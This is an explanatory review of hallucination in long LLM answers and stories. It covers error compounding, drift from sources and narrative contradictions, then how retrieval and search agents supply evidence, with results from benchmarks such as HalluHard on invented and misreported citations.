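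In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) puts more weight on errors that follow errors. In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported when the claim before it was unsupported. Zhao and colleagues had found a similar link in GPT-4o but called it weak, because the correlation between neighbouring claims was only about 0.1. But if 9% of claims are false, a correlation of 0.1 means an error rate of roughly 18% after a false claim and 8% after a true one, so the two results are closer than the papers' descriptions suggest. Neither result shows that one error causes the next, since neighbouring claims often concern the same obscure topic.

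Chakrabarti also estimated how the rate of unsupported claims changes between the start and end of a response. These are the results on a set of factual prompts called LongFact++, with the final rate calculated from the other two columns:

| Model | Unsupported at the start | Relative rise | Unsupported at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.0% | 14% | 72% |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.5% | 87% | 49% |
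| Qwen3-14B | 18.7% | 82% | 34% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.1% | 153% | 28% |

Accuracy declines within a response at every model size, as it did in GPT-4o. This finding is better supported than Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable, which is based on the relative rise in errors tending to grow with size. That conclusion is hard to accept because the largest model still ends with the lowest error rate in the table. Its error rate starts so low that a rise of 17 percentage points more than doubles it.

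### Drift away from the evidence

When a model writes from a document, its own output accumulates between the document and the next word. By the end of a 2,000-word summary, that output is well over 2,000 tokens long. It competes with the document for attention, as other text in the context window does, and it is also the most recent text there.

Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, looked for the effect in summaries by splitting each one into five equal parts and scoring, from 0 to 1, how well the source supported the claims in each part. In long summaries of 8,000-token Wikipedia articles, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.76 in the first part and 0.61 in the last. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o mini declined similarly, but Mistral 7B did not, and often scored lowest at the start. Scores for human-written summaries of news articles dipped in the middle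 and recovered, so a weak ending is not inherent to summarising.

The decline is reasonably well established for these small models from 2024, but its cause is not. Yang and colleagues found that Llama put nearly four times as much attention on the last sentence of its summary as on the first or middle one, while Mistral, which had no decline, divided its attention evenly. This is consistent with drift, but the comparison covers only two models, and nobody altered the attention to see whether the errors changed. The model may also have run short of material, as GPT-4o did in the biographies, because the instructions asked for summaries up to 30% as long as the source. The scoring method could also exaggerate the decline, because it compared each claim with one piece of the source at a time, so an accurate closing sentence that combined several pieces could score poorly.

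### Contradictions in long stories and reports

A story can contradict itself even though fiction has no outside source to check it against. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced ConStory-Bench, a set of 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. OpenAI's o4-mini searched each story for 19 kinds of contradiction and had to quote both conflicting passages. In one example, a hospital file gives a patient's name as Michael Johnson, but his identity card then gives it as Robert Wilson.

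Errors of factual detail, such as names, numbers and appearances, were the most common, followed by errors of time and plot. GPT-5 had the fewest errors, at 0.11 per 10,000 words, compared with 0.31 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Li and colleagues place most contradictions between 40% and 60% of the way through a story, though their averages for most kinds are slightly earlier, between 34% and 49%. The original fact usually appeared in the first third. On average, the gap between the original fact and the contradiction was 31% of the story's length for geography and 30% for dates. For slips in narrative perspective it was only 5%, which suggests a local lapse rather than a forgotten fact.

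The true rates are probably higher. In a test with 1,000 planted contradictions, the automatic checker found 55%, and two professional novelists found only 17%. A checker that misses more in long texts could also make long stories look better than they are. Wan and Chen (2026) observed this in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*. When a model judged whole novels, the measured density of contradictions fell by about 40% between 20,000 and 50,000 words, although the writing had not improved.

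They therefore counted only contradictions that appeared in roughly the last 10,000 words, though the judge could also read the earlier text. They compared two ways of writing a novel chapter by chapter. In one, the model saw the outline and a summary that it rewrote after every chapter. In the other, it kept a structured record of characters, past events and unresolved plot threads, and could search earlier chapters.

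| Contradictions per 10,000 words | 10,000-word story | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, rewritten summary | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, structured record | 6.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rewritten summary | 9.2 | 10.9 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, structured record | 6.4 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.2 |

With the rewritten summary, most of the increase had occurred by 20,000 words. These rates are many times those in ConStory-Bench, but the judge and the counting rule differ, so they are not evidence that newer models write less consistently. The comparison between methods is more reliable because the same judge scored both methods.

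Reports can contradict themselves in the same way, for example by giving one revenue figure in the summary and another in a later chapter. *TVIR* (2026), a test of research agents, counts such conflicts separately from factual accuracy and citation errors.

### What a remedy would have to do

To counter compounding, a remedy has to make each claim more reliable or remove unreliable ones. If a text makes 100 independent claims, each with a 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct is 37%. A checker that corrected nine in ten errors without adding any would raise that chance to 90%.

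Self-conditioning makes the timing of such checks important, because an uncorrected error becomes context for everything after it. The model's own uncertainty is not a reliable way to detect errors. Li and colleagues found that two Qwen3 models were less certain in contradictory passages than elsewhere. But Chakrabarti found that a common warning sign, the variation in meaning across a model's repeated answers, was about 30% weaker for false claims that followed another false claim than for the first in a run. Training has had mixed results. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained models on examples of corrected mistakes, but the models often detected an error and then repeated it. Nam and colleagues had more success using reinforcement learning to reward small models for right answers despite planted wrong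 ones, though this did not reliably teach the models to correct their own mistakes.

A model that runs out of facts needs new ones or must be allowed to stop. If the facts are already there but far back in its context, one remedy is to bring them close to where the model uses them, as Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) do in *Micro-Macro Retrieval*. Another is to divide the work. Yang and colleagues divided it by having Llama summarise a document in pieces and merge the results, which raised the score of the last fifth from 0.64 to 0.75.

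To prevent contradictions, a system has to store what the text has established and check it before writing more. A record of the current state and access to the original wording both help. In 20,000-word stories by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Wan and Chen counted 8.4 contradictions per 10,000 words when the system had both the record and tools for searching and correcting earlier chapters, 9.4 without the record, and 9.8 without the tools.

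## How retrieval supplies evidence before and during writing

Retrieval can supply new facts when a model lacks reliable ones. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that splits and indexes the documents once, before anyone asks a question. For each question, it then prepares a query, searches the index, filters the results and writes an answer. Each step uses the previous step's output, so evidence lost early is usually not recovered.

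### From documents to prompt

A whole document is often too long to compare with a question, so the system splits it into passages. The simplest method makes each passage a fixed number of tokens long and lets neighbouring passages overlap a little.

The retriever then ranks the passages for each query. BM25, a formula from the 1990s that remains a strong baseline, ranks them by the words they share with the query. With common settings, a passage's score is:

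$$\sum_{w} r_w \times \frac{2.2\, f_w}{f_w + 1.2\,(0.25 + 0.75\,\ell)}$$

The sum runs over the words in the query. The factor $r_w$ is larger for words that occur in fewer passages, $f_w$ counts how often the word occurs in the passage, and $\ell$ is the passage's length divided by the average. In a passage of average length, the fraction is 1 for a word that occurs once, about 1.4 for two occurrences and about 2 for ten, so further repetition soon adds little. A query word missing from the passage adds nothing, even if the passage contains a synonym.

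Embeddings can match synonyms. A neural network turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which the system stores in advance. When a question arrives, a query encoder turns it into a list of the same length. To score a passage, the retriever multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. It returns the passages with the highest totals. "Spectacles" and "glasses" should get similar embeddings, but two product codes that differ by one digit may also get similar ones. Tang and colleagues therefore think BM25 is often safer for names, identifiers and code.

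Many systems run both searches and merge the rankings. Reciprocal rank fusion typically gives a passage a score of $1/(60 + \text{rank})$ for each list and adds the scores. A passage ranked third on both lists scores 0.032, while one ranked first on one list and hundredth on the other scores 0.023. A reranker can then process the question together with each candidate passage. This is more accurate than comparing separately computed embeddings but too slow for a whole collection, so a system might retrieve 100 passages, rerank them and insert the best five into the prompt.

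### The 2020 formula

The name "retrieval-augmented generation" comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system computes the probability of an answer as a weighted average over the passages it retrieves:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer and $z$ a retrieved passage. The retriever supplies the weight $p(z \mid x)$, and the language model supplies $p(y \mid x, z)$, the probability of the answer when it reads that passage. The result is approximate because the sum covers only the best $k$ passages. With three passages, it might look like this:

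| Passage | Retriever's weight | Probability of the answer | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.61 |

If the retriever swapped the weights of A and C, the total would fall to 0.21, even though the passages and the language model stayed the same.

This version assumes that one passage supports the whole answer. Lewis and colleagues also built a version that averages over the passages at every token. Suppose an answer has two words, and two passages are weighted equally. Passage A gives the first word a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1, while passage B gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Averaging over whole answers gives $0.5 \times 0.09 + 0.5 \times 0.09 = 0.09$, while averaging at each word gives $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. The token version did better at writing clues for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. These clues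 often combine two facts, such as the titles of two Hemingway novels.

The collection was Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words. Training adjusted the query encoder and the language model together, without labels showing which passage was right. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the system gave the exact answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 34.5% for a model with 11 billion parameters and no retrieval. A correct answer doesn't prove that the search worked, because the system was also right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer, presumably by drawing on parametric memory.

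Most current systems no longer compute this average. They put all $k$ passages into one prompt and let the model's attention weight them, so the retriever's scores affect only which passages are included and in what order. The formula still separates two kinds of failure. Either the right passage is missing from the sum, or the model gives the right answer a low probability even when that passage is in its input.

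### Where evidence gets lost

Splitting a document into passages can separate a fact from its subject. Suppose a history of Harlow Foods names the company on page one, and page three says "It closed the Leeds factory in 2019." A passage that starts with that sentence doesn't contain the company's name, so a search for "Harlow Foods Leeds" may rank it below a passage about another firm's factory. Late chunking, one of the remedies Tang and colleagues review, runs the whole document through the embedding network before dividing it, so the numbers for "it" can reflect the earlier mention of Harlow Foods. Other methods have a language model find the places where the topic changes and cut there.

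Longer passages keep more facts with their subjects, but one embedding must then represent more topics. *SkillRep* (2026), a study of how AI agents find written instructions for a task, tested this by adding irrelevant sections to the correct documents. When each document had a single embedding, the additions hurt retrieval by diluting the relevant content, not by making the documents longer.

A question may also use different words from the source that answers it. Some systems add likely questions to each document before indexing it. Others have a model write a hypothetical answer and search with that, since an answer usually resembles the source more than a question does. But the search may then match details the model invented. If the hypothetical answer dates the Eiffel Tower to 1899, documents with the same mistake move up the ranking.

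Some questions need several documents, and the first contains the search terms for the second. One test question is why the founder of Versus died. A page about Versus can name the founder, but the cause of death may be on the founder's own page. A system can split the question into two, but because the question doesn't name the founder, it can't write the second query until it has read the first result.

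### How much an embedding can represent

*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) proves that a search using embeddings of a given size can return only a limited number of different result sets. Suppose a collection has $n$ passages and users might want any $k$ of them. Each possible set needs its own query embedding, which must score every wanted passage at least $2\gamma$ above every unwanted one, where $\gamma$ is a safety margin.

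All the embeddings have length 1. Query embeddings for two different sets must then lie at least $2\gamma$ apart, so balls of radius $\gamma$ around them do not overlap. All these balls fit inside a single ball of radius $1 + \gamma$. Comparing volumes in $d$ dimensions (one for each number in the embedding) shows how many can fit:

$$\binom{n}{k} \leq \left(1 + \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^d$$

The left side is the number of possible sets. With a margin of 0.1, embeddings need at least this many numbers:

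| Passages in the collection | Sets of 2 | Sets of 10 | Sets of 100 | Sets of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 1 billion | 17 | 81 | 713 | 6,177 |

Embeddings for web-scale search usually have fewer than 1,000 numbers, and the largest used in research have about 4,096. The limit therefore looks serious for a query that could need any 1,000 passages, but not for one that needs ten.

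*Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) gives a more reassuring result. The embedding size needed for the best possible margin grows in proportion to $k \log(n/k)$, so a collection can grow a thousandfold while the embeddings grow only modestly. The paper also shows that the best margin is about $1/(2\sqrt{k})$, however large the embeddings. For sets of 100 that is 0.05, so the margin of 0.1 used for the two right-hand columns cannot be achieved at any embedding size. With achievable margins, the bounds for a million passages fall to about 335 and 1,900.

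Weller and colleagues argue that real systems need far more than the minimum. Their LIMIT test has 50,000 short descriptions of people and their likes, and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes apples?" Each question has two correct answers, and together the questions cover nearly every pair of 46 people. Even with 100 results per question, leading embedding models struggled to find 20% of the correct descriptions, while BM25 found nearly all of them. BM25's advantage depended on exact wording. In a version with only the 46 relevant descriptions, replacing the likes with synonyms cut its score by more than 89%, compared with 39% for an embedding model from the Qwen3 family.

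The proven limit can't explain these failures. When Weller and colleagues chose the embeddings freely instead of deriving them from text, 12 numbers per embedding were enough to return every pair from the 46 descriptions. Real embedding models still failed with thousands of numbers per embedding. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read all 46 descriptions and 1,000 questions in one prompt, answered every question correctly.

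In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) traced poor retrieval to the query encoder. They kept the stored embeddings of 20 datasets fixed and used the known answers to calculate a good query embedding for each question. On nearly all the datasets, these query embeddings could retrieve at least 95% of the right documents. Those from real query encoders rarely retrieved more than half, and often less than a quarter.

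Training on example questions did not close the gap. On BRIGHT, a set of questions that often share few words with their sources, a trained Qwen3 encoder found 98% of the right documents for questions it had trained on but 25% for new ones. The 95% is an optimistic upper bound, because it shows only that a good query embedding exists, and a real encoder has to produce that embedding without access to the answer. Wikum and colleagues also proved that a broad class of training methods would need exponentially many steps to learn one artificial search task, but the proof doesn't show that ordinary questions are as hard.

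A retriever can also store a separate embedding for every token. It then matches each query token with its most similar passage token and adds up the scores. After training, a model of this kind found 99.8% of the right documents for new LIMIT questions, while the Qwen3 encoder found 6.8%. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) proved that for some constructed tasks a single embedding would have to be exponentially large, whereas a set of embeddings of manageable size is enough. Storing an embedding for every token makes the index larger and the search slower.

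### How many passages to insert

Inserting more passages raises the chance that the evidence is among them, but it also adds irrelevant text and conflicting statements that can make the model less likely to use that evidence. Suppose five passages include the evidence 70% of the time and the model then answers correctly 90% of the time, which gives 63% correct answers. If 20 passages include the evidence 85% of the time but the model then answers correctly only 70% of the time, the share of correct answers falls to just under 60%.

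The best number of passages to retrieve depends on the model, the collection and the question. Feng and colleagues varied this number for Micro-Macro Retrieval and for an earlier search agent. On one question set, both did best with five passages per search, but using three or eight lowered performance by less than two percentage points. Some rerankers choose a different number for each question.

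The passages that most resemble the question are not always the most useful. If the top five all state the same fact, four of them add nothing. *From Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) to Agentic Deep Research*, a tutorial outline by Dong, Sharma and colleagues that draws on about 2,000 papers, reports that a passage's relevance correlates only weakly with the quality of the answer, and that its informativeness matters more.

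### Searching again while writing

A short question usually contains the words needed to find its answer, but a request for a long text often doesn't. A search for "Joe Biden" may return passages about his presidency and nothing about his education. The system could retrieve far more passages at the start, but the details required become clear only once the model begins to write. One large search would also place the evidence for the last section thousands of tokens before the sentences that use it.

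Early systems searched again at fixed intervals and used the latest text as the query. That text describes what the model has just covered, which may have little to do with what comes next. *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced FLARE, in which the model first drafted the next sentence. If the model gave every token in the draft a probability above a threshold, the system kept the sentence. Otherwise, the system searched using the draft as the query, and the model rewrote the sentence with the results in its context.

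A draft can mislead the search, as when the model writes that Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania (he went to the University of Delaware). FLARE therefore removed the uncertain words from the query or turned them into a question, such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?" Jiang and colleagues tested it with a GPT-3.5 model on up to 500 examples per task. The summaries have a score for factual consistency, and the other columns give the percentage of exact matches:

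| Method | Multi-step questions | Yes/no questions | Ambiguous questions | Topic summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 28.2 | 72.9 | 33.8 | 47.1 |
| One search | 39.4 | 68.6 | 40.0 | 52.4 |
| Search with each previous sentence | 39.0 | 71.0 | 39.9 | 52.6 |
| FLARE | 51.0 | 77.3 | 41.3 | 53.4 |

FLARE's large gain was on multi-step questions. On ambiguous questions and topic summaries, which call for longer answers, it beat a single search by only about one point. Neither method helped much on ELI5, a set of open-ended questions that need detailed explanations. On yes/no questions, a single search led to worse answers than no search. FLARE's answers to these questions also got worse when it searched for more than half of the sentences, probably because needless results distracted the model. Its main weakness is that it doesn't search when the model is confident in a false sentence.

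Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, trained a model to produce its own signals instead of relying on token probabilities. Before each sentence, the model writes a marker for whether to search. If it searches, it writes one candidate sentence for each passage and adds markers for whether the passage is relevant, whether it supports the sentence and how useful the response is. The system ranks the candidates by:

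$$\text{score} = p(\text{sentence}) + \sum_{G} w_G\, s_G$$

Here $s_G$ is the probability of the best rating for relevance, support or usefulness, and the developer sets the weights $w_G$. Suppose two candidate sentences differ only in likelihood and support, and support has a weight of 1. A sentence with a likelihood of 0.6 and a support rating of 0.3 scores 0.9 on these two terms. It ranks below a sentence with a likelihood of 0.4 and a support rating of 0.9, which scores 1.3.

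To train the model to use the markers, Asai and colleagues had GPT-4 label between 4,000 and 20,000 examples of each type, then trained a smaller critic model on them. The critic inserted markers into a large set of training texts, and the final model learned to predict words and markers together, so it could write without the critic. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions outperformed ChatGPT on several tasks that required factual knowledge, but the reliability of their checks depended on how well the model judged whether a passage supported a sentence.

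### Agents trained to search

Since then, developers have increasingly trained models to control the whole search. A search agent is a model that can write a query in the middle of its reasoning, read the results and decide whether to search again. Search-R1, one of the systems that Tang and colleagues review, learned to do this through reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat choices that lead to higher rewards. Gemini Deep Research, OpenAI Deep Research and Claude Research similarly plan a series of searches before they write a report.

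One common training method has the model attempt each question several times and compares the rewards. The adjustment for attempt $i$ depends on:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If two of five attempts earn a reward of 1 and three earn 0, each successful attempt gets a value of about 1.22 and each of the others about −0.82. Training then makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely, including when to search and what to search for. It skips the text the search engine returned, because the model did not write it.

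A reward for the final answer alone can't show which searches helped. If an agent makes five searches and only one finds the evidence, all five get the same credit. Newer methods therefore also reward individual steps. IGPO, for example, bases its rewards on how much information each turn adds, while TeaRAG also takes efficiency into account. Tang and colleagues recommend agents when the search can't be planned in advance, but note that a fixed pipeline may be cheaper and more reliable for simple questions.

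### Micro-Macro Retrieval

Even a good search agent can lose track of a fact between finding it and writing the answer. Feng and colleagues designed Micro-Macro Retrieval to bring the fact back when the model needs it. While reasoning, the model can search an outside collection any number of times, a step called macro retrieval. When it finds a fact that answers the question, it saves the fact under a label in a small store. Before writing a sentence of the answer, it looks up the fact by label, and the software inserts the stored value at that point. This step is called micro retrieval. The model is instructed to base its answer only on stored facts and to say so if a lookup fails.

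In their worked example, a hotel guest wants the cheapest available suite after a VIP discount. One search finds room 301 at 200 and room 302 at 220, and another confirms that the guest is a VIP. The model works out discounted prices of 180 and 198, then saves "180" and "301" under separate labels. While writing the answer, it looks up the saved price and writes a sentence about it, then does the same for the room number.

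The model uses a 10% discount, but neither search result in this simplified example mentions a rate. If the rate were wrong, the memory store would keep the wrong price and the answer would repeat it. Micro retrieval can stop a model from forgetting a conclusion, but it doesn't check whether the conclusion was right.

Placing a fact beside the sentence that uses it is sensible because recent text tends to have a strong influence on what a model writes. Feng and colleagues justify this design by arguing that attention to evidence weakens steadily with distance. That argument is too simple, since many models also do well with information at the very start of a long input.

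#### Rewards and training

The reward for a correct answer combines three scores:

$$r = s_{\text{final}} + \tfrac{1}{3}\, s_{\text{key}} + \tfrac{1}{10}\, s_{\text{cons}}$$

Each score is an F1 value between 0 and 1. The first compares the final answer with the reference answer, the second compares the stored facts with the reference answer, and the third compares the final answer with the stored facts. A perfect attempt gets about 1.43. A correct answer with nothing useful in the store gets 1, so saving the right facts can add as much as 0.43. A wrong answer gets 0.1 if it is in the required format and 0 otherwise.

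None of these reward terms compares the stored facts with the passages. A model that saved an answer it had learned in training would receive the full reward, even if its searches had found nothing. The reward therefore encourages correct answers that match the store, but doesn't directly encourage grounding in retrieved documents.

The model first learns to search and save facts, then in a second training stage learns to look them up while answering. When Feng and colleagues trained both skills at once, a three-billion-parameter model answered 13.2% of HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 38.7% after two-stage training. Ordinary retrieval with a single search reached 21.0% without special training. Training both skills at once likely does worse because a model early in training rarely completes the whole sequence correctly, so it seldom receives a reward to learn from.

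#### Results

The main tests used versions of Qwen2.5 with three and seven billion parameters. The models trained on 19,938 questions from MuSiQue and searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, with five passages per search. All four question sets ask for short answers that usually require at least two facts. These are the percentages of exact matches for the larger model:

| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
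|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 19.2 | 25.8 | 3.8 | 10.4 |
| One search | 31.9 | 25.8 | 6.2 | 20.8 |
| ReSearch | 43.5 | 47.6 | 22.3 | 42.4 |
| Micro-Macro Retrieval | 44.1 | 48.9 | 24.1 | 44.6 |

ReSearch is a search agent trained with reinforcement learning, but it lacks Micro-Macro Retrieval's store. Most of the improvement over a single search comes from learning to search repeatedly, and Micro-Macro Retrieval adds another 0.6 to 2.2 points. With the smaller model, it scored 1.2 to 1.5 points higher than ReSearch on three datasets and 0.1 points lower on HotpotQA. With Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, its average gain over ReSearch was about 0.9 points.

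Some of the published figures need checking. Bamboogle has 125 questions, so the score from a single run must be a multiple of 0.8%. The unrounded score of 44.56% is not, though it could be an average of several runs. The smaller model's scores on MuSiQue and Bamboogle (20.87% and 39.58%) are identical to those listed for a different method with the larger model, which looks like a copying error.

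In an ablation, Feng and colleagues tested what the lookups contribute by giving the larger model all its stored facts at the start of the answer instead of letting it look them up one at a time. Its score on MuSiQue fell from 24.12% to 23.38%, a difference of about 18 questions out of 2,417. ReSearch scored 22.30%, so saving the key facts seems to have helped at least as much as placing each one beside its sentence. With only one random seed, chance could explain a difference this small.

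Passage length had little effect on the method's scores. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the smaller model scored 39.4% with passages of 50 words, 40.1% with 100 and 39.7% with 150. The store was also small, averaging between 55 and 88 tokens, and answering took less than 10% longer than with ReSearch.

When the model had to answer three questions in one response, the gains over ReSearch were larger, ranging from 1.8 points on HotpotQA to 3.7 on MuSiQue. This fits the idea that a store becomes more useful as more text separates a fact from its use. But the answers were still short, and outputs for single questions averaged no more than about 500 tokens, including the reasoning. Feng and colleagues present the method as a remedy for hallucination in long-form writing, but they did not test it on reports or biographies that make dozens of claims.

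## How far retrieval reduces false statements in long answers

Search agents learn mostly from questions with short answers, but many users want several paragraphs of facts. Without search, some of the strongest models guess at least half the time when they don't know a fact. The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis measures this with *AA-Omniscience*, a set of 6,000 factual questions in six fields that models answer from parametric memory. An AI agent wrote the questions from academic and industry sources, and the scoring penalizes wrong guesses.

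The firm also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines the other 20. Its hallucination rate is 20/40, or 50%, although it answered only 20% of the questions wrongly.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates for October 2026. The wrong answers in this table are calculated from the other columns:

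| Model | Hallucination rate | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | about 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | about 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | about 17% |

The share of right answers for Opus 5.5 is an estimate. It assumes that the overall score, 48 for this model, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which fits the figures for both Gemini models. If so, Opus 5.5 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but made nearly four times as many false statements. Carbon also answered more questions correctly than Argon and made more false statements, so a model that gets more answers right does not necessarily make fewer false statements.

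GPT-6 Astra's rate was also 50% in October. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) found that models tended to guess about obscure real works and papers but to decline questions about invented ones. They asked several models 350 short questions, including what the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by the artist Abir Karmakar, are and which gallery represented a work that never existed. Fan and colleagues suspect that an obscure work leaves a few traces in the training data, enough to lead a model to guess. Because these works exist, search can also find information about them.

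### How HalluHard works

The main experiment by Fan and colleagues, published in February 2026, tests longer answers with and without web search. HalluHard has 950 opening questions:

- **Law (250):** 200 come from an audit of commercial legal research tools that Magesh, Surani and colleagues published in 2025. A language model wrote another 50 in the style of past California bar exams, and a law student checked them.
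- **Research (250):** A model wrote these from the abstracts of scientific papers published up to 2023. Half of the papers had more than 1,000 citations and half had between 5 and 30.
- **Medicine (250):** These ask about published clinical guidelines, such as those of NICE, the body that issues them in England.
- **Coding (200):** These ask for help in Python, R, Scala or Elixir. One asks for five Scala libraries that implement a particular way of synchronising a cluster of computers.

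After the model under test answers, a second language model plays the user and writes a follow-up question based on the conversation. It does this twice, so each conversation has three turns, and the model under test sees everything said so far. Every question in law, research and medicine comes with an instruction to cite a source beside each factual claim.

HalluHard's automatic judge then splits the answers into atomic claims, each paired with its citation. For each claim, it runs up to five searches and decides after each one whether it has enough evidence. It can open whole web pages and PDFs, from which it keeps about 1,500 words of the most relevant text, whereas SAFE, the earlier claim checker, reads only the short extracts that Google shows with its results. Opening the full document helps when the evidence is in a table or a footnote. If the judge still can't decide, it passes the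 claim to a model that can search the web freely.

A claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't exist, if the citation has the wrong details, or if the source doesn't fully support the claim. In coding, where citations are rare, the judge checks the whole response for packages, functions or installation commands that don't exist. One such error fails the response.

To check the judge, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours on roughly 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The table shows how often different judgments agreed:

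| Comparison | Does the source exist? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| The two students with each other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search, with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

The judge's six-point lead over SAFE in the last column amounts to about seven claims, so it is weak evidence at best. In law, a human annotator reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 94% on whether the source existed and 86% on whether it supported the claim. Reviewing decisions already made may have encouraged the annotator to agree.

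Many of the disagreements were about strictness. For example, the judge rejected two things that the students accepted. One was a citation in which the model gave an article's last page as 644 instead of 645. The other was a claim that cited a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck but included sample questions for physics students that the model had added and the book doesn't contain.

HalluHard counts a true statement with a wrong page number as a hallucination, so its rates are not rates of false statements. Without search, a model has to recall the citation as well as the fact, which gives it more ways to fail. Part of any improvement from search will therefore come from better citations for statements that were already true.

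### What web search changed

Fan and colleagues ran the test with and without search on two models from late 2025. The figures for law, research and medicine are percentages of claims, while those for coding are percentages of responses:

| Field | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
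| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved the average rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut it by nearly a third for GPT-5.2-thinking. The largest gains were in research and medicine, where the models did worst without search. GPT-5-thinking, released four months before GPT-5.2, averaged 64.8% without search. GPT-5.2-thinking's average without search was 11 points lower, and adding search lowered it by nearly 16 more.

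With search, the rate rose from 33.5% to 35.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking in law and from 25.7% to 29.0% for Opus 4.5 in coding, the latter mostly because of its answers about Elixir. Neither increase is good evidence that search does harm, because differences of two or three points could easily be chance. When Fan and colleagues ran GLM-4.7, an open-weight model, at three temperature settings, its rate in law moved between 64.6% and 69.4% with no consistent direction. But in both cases search clearly didn't bring the large improvements it brought elsewhere.

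On legal questions, reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's rate of false statements more than search did. Without search, the rate fell from 46.4% with reasoning switched off to 25.7% at the highest effort. The decline was uneven, with 28.8% at low effort and 33.5% at medium, the setting used for the comparison with search. More effort did not help Opus 4.5, whose rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2%. Fan and colleagues point out that models that reason more also tend to write longer answers with more sources, which creates more chances for error.

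At the best average rate of unsupported claims, Opus 4.5's 29.6% on research questions, an answer with ten independent claims would have about a 3% chance of being fully supported. A careful reader would therefore still have to check nearly every answer.

### Invented sources and unsupported claims

HalluHard distinguishes two kinds of citation failure. In a reference failure, the source doesn't exist or the details given don't identify it. In a content failure, the source doesn't support the claim. For example, one model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but wrote that the set covers time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires questions whose answers do not change over time.

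Search nearly eliminated reference failures but left many content failures. These are the percentages of claims on research questions:

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference failures | 38.6 | 7.0 | 28.1 | 6.4 |
| Content failures | 83.9 | 29.5 | 73.8 | 51.6 |
| Real source that doesn't support the claim | 45.4 | 22.6 | 47.2 | 46.2 |

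The first two rows overlap because the judge normally also counts a claim that cites a nonexistent source as a content failure, since such a source can't support it. Subtracting the reference failures from the overall hallucination rate removes the overlap and gives the last row.

The models differ sharply in that row. With search, Opus 4.5 invented far fewer sources and misreported real ones half as often. GPT-5.2-thinking's rate fell by 22.7 points, almost entirely because it cited fewer bad references. The share of its claims that misreported a real source barely changed.

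Checking whether each cited paper exists would catch about 37% of GPT-5.2-thinking's faulty claims when the model answers without search, but only 12% when it answers with search. Search makes the remaining errors harder to spot because each comes with a citation that looks right.

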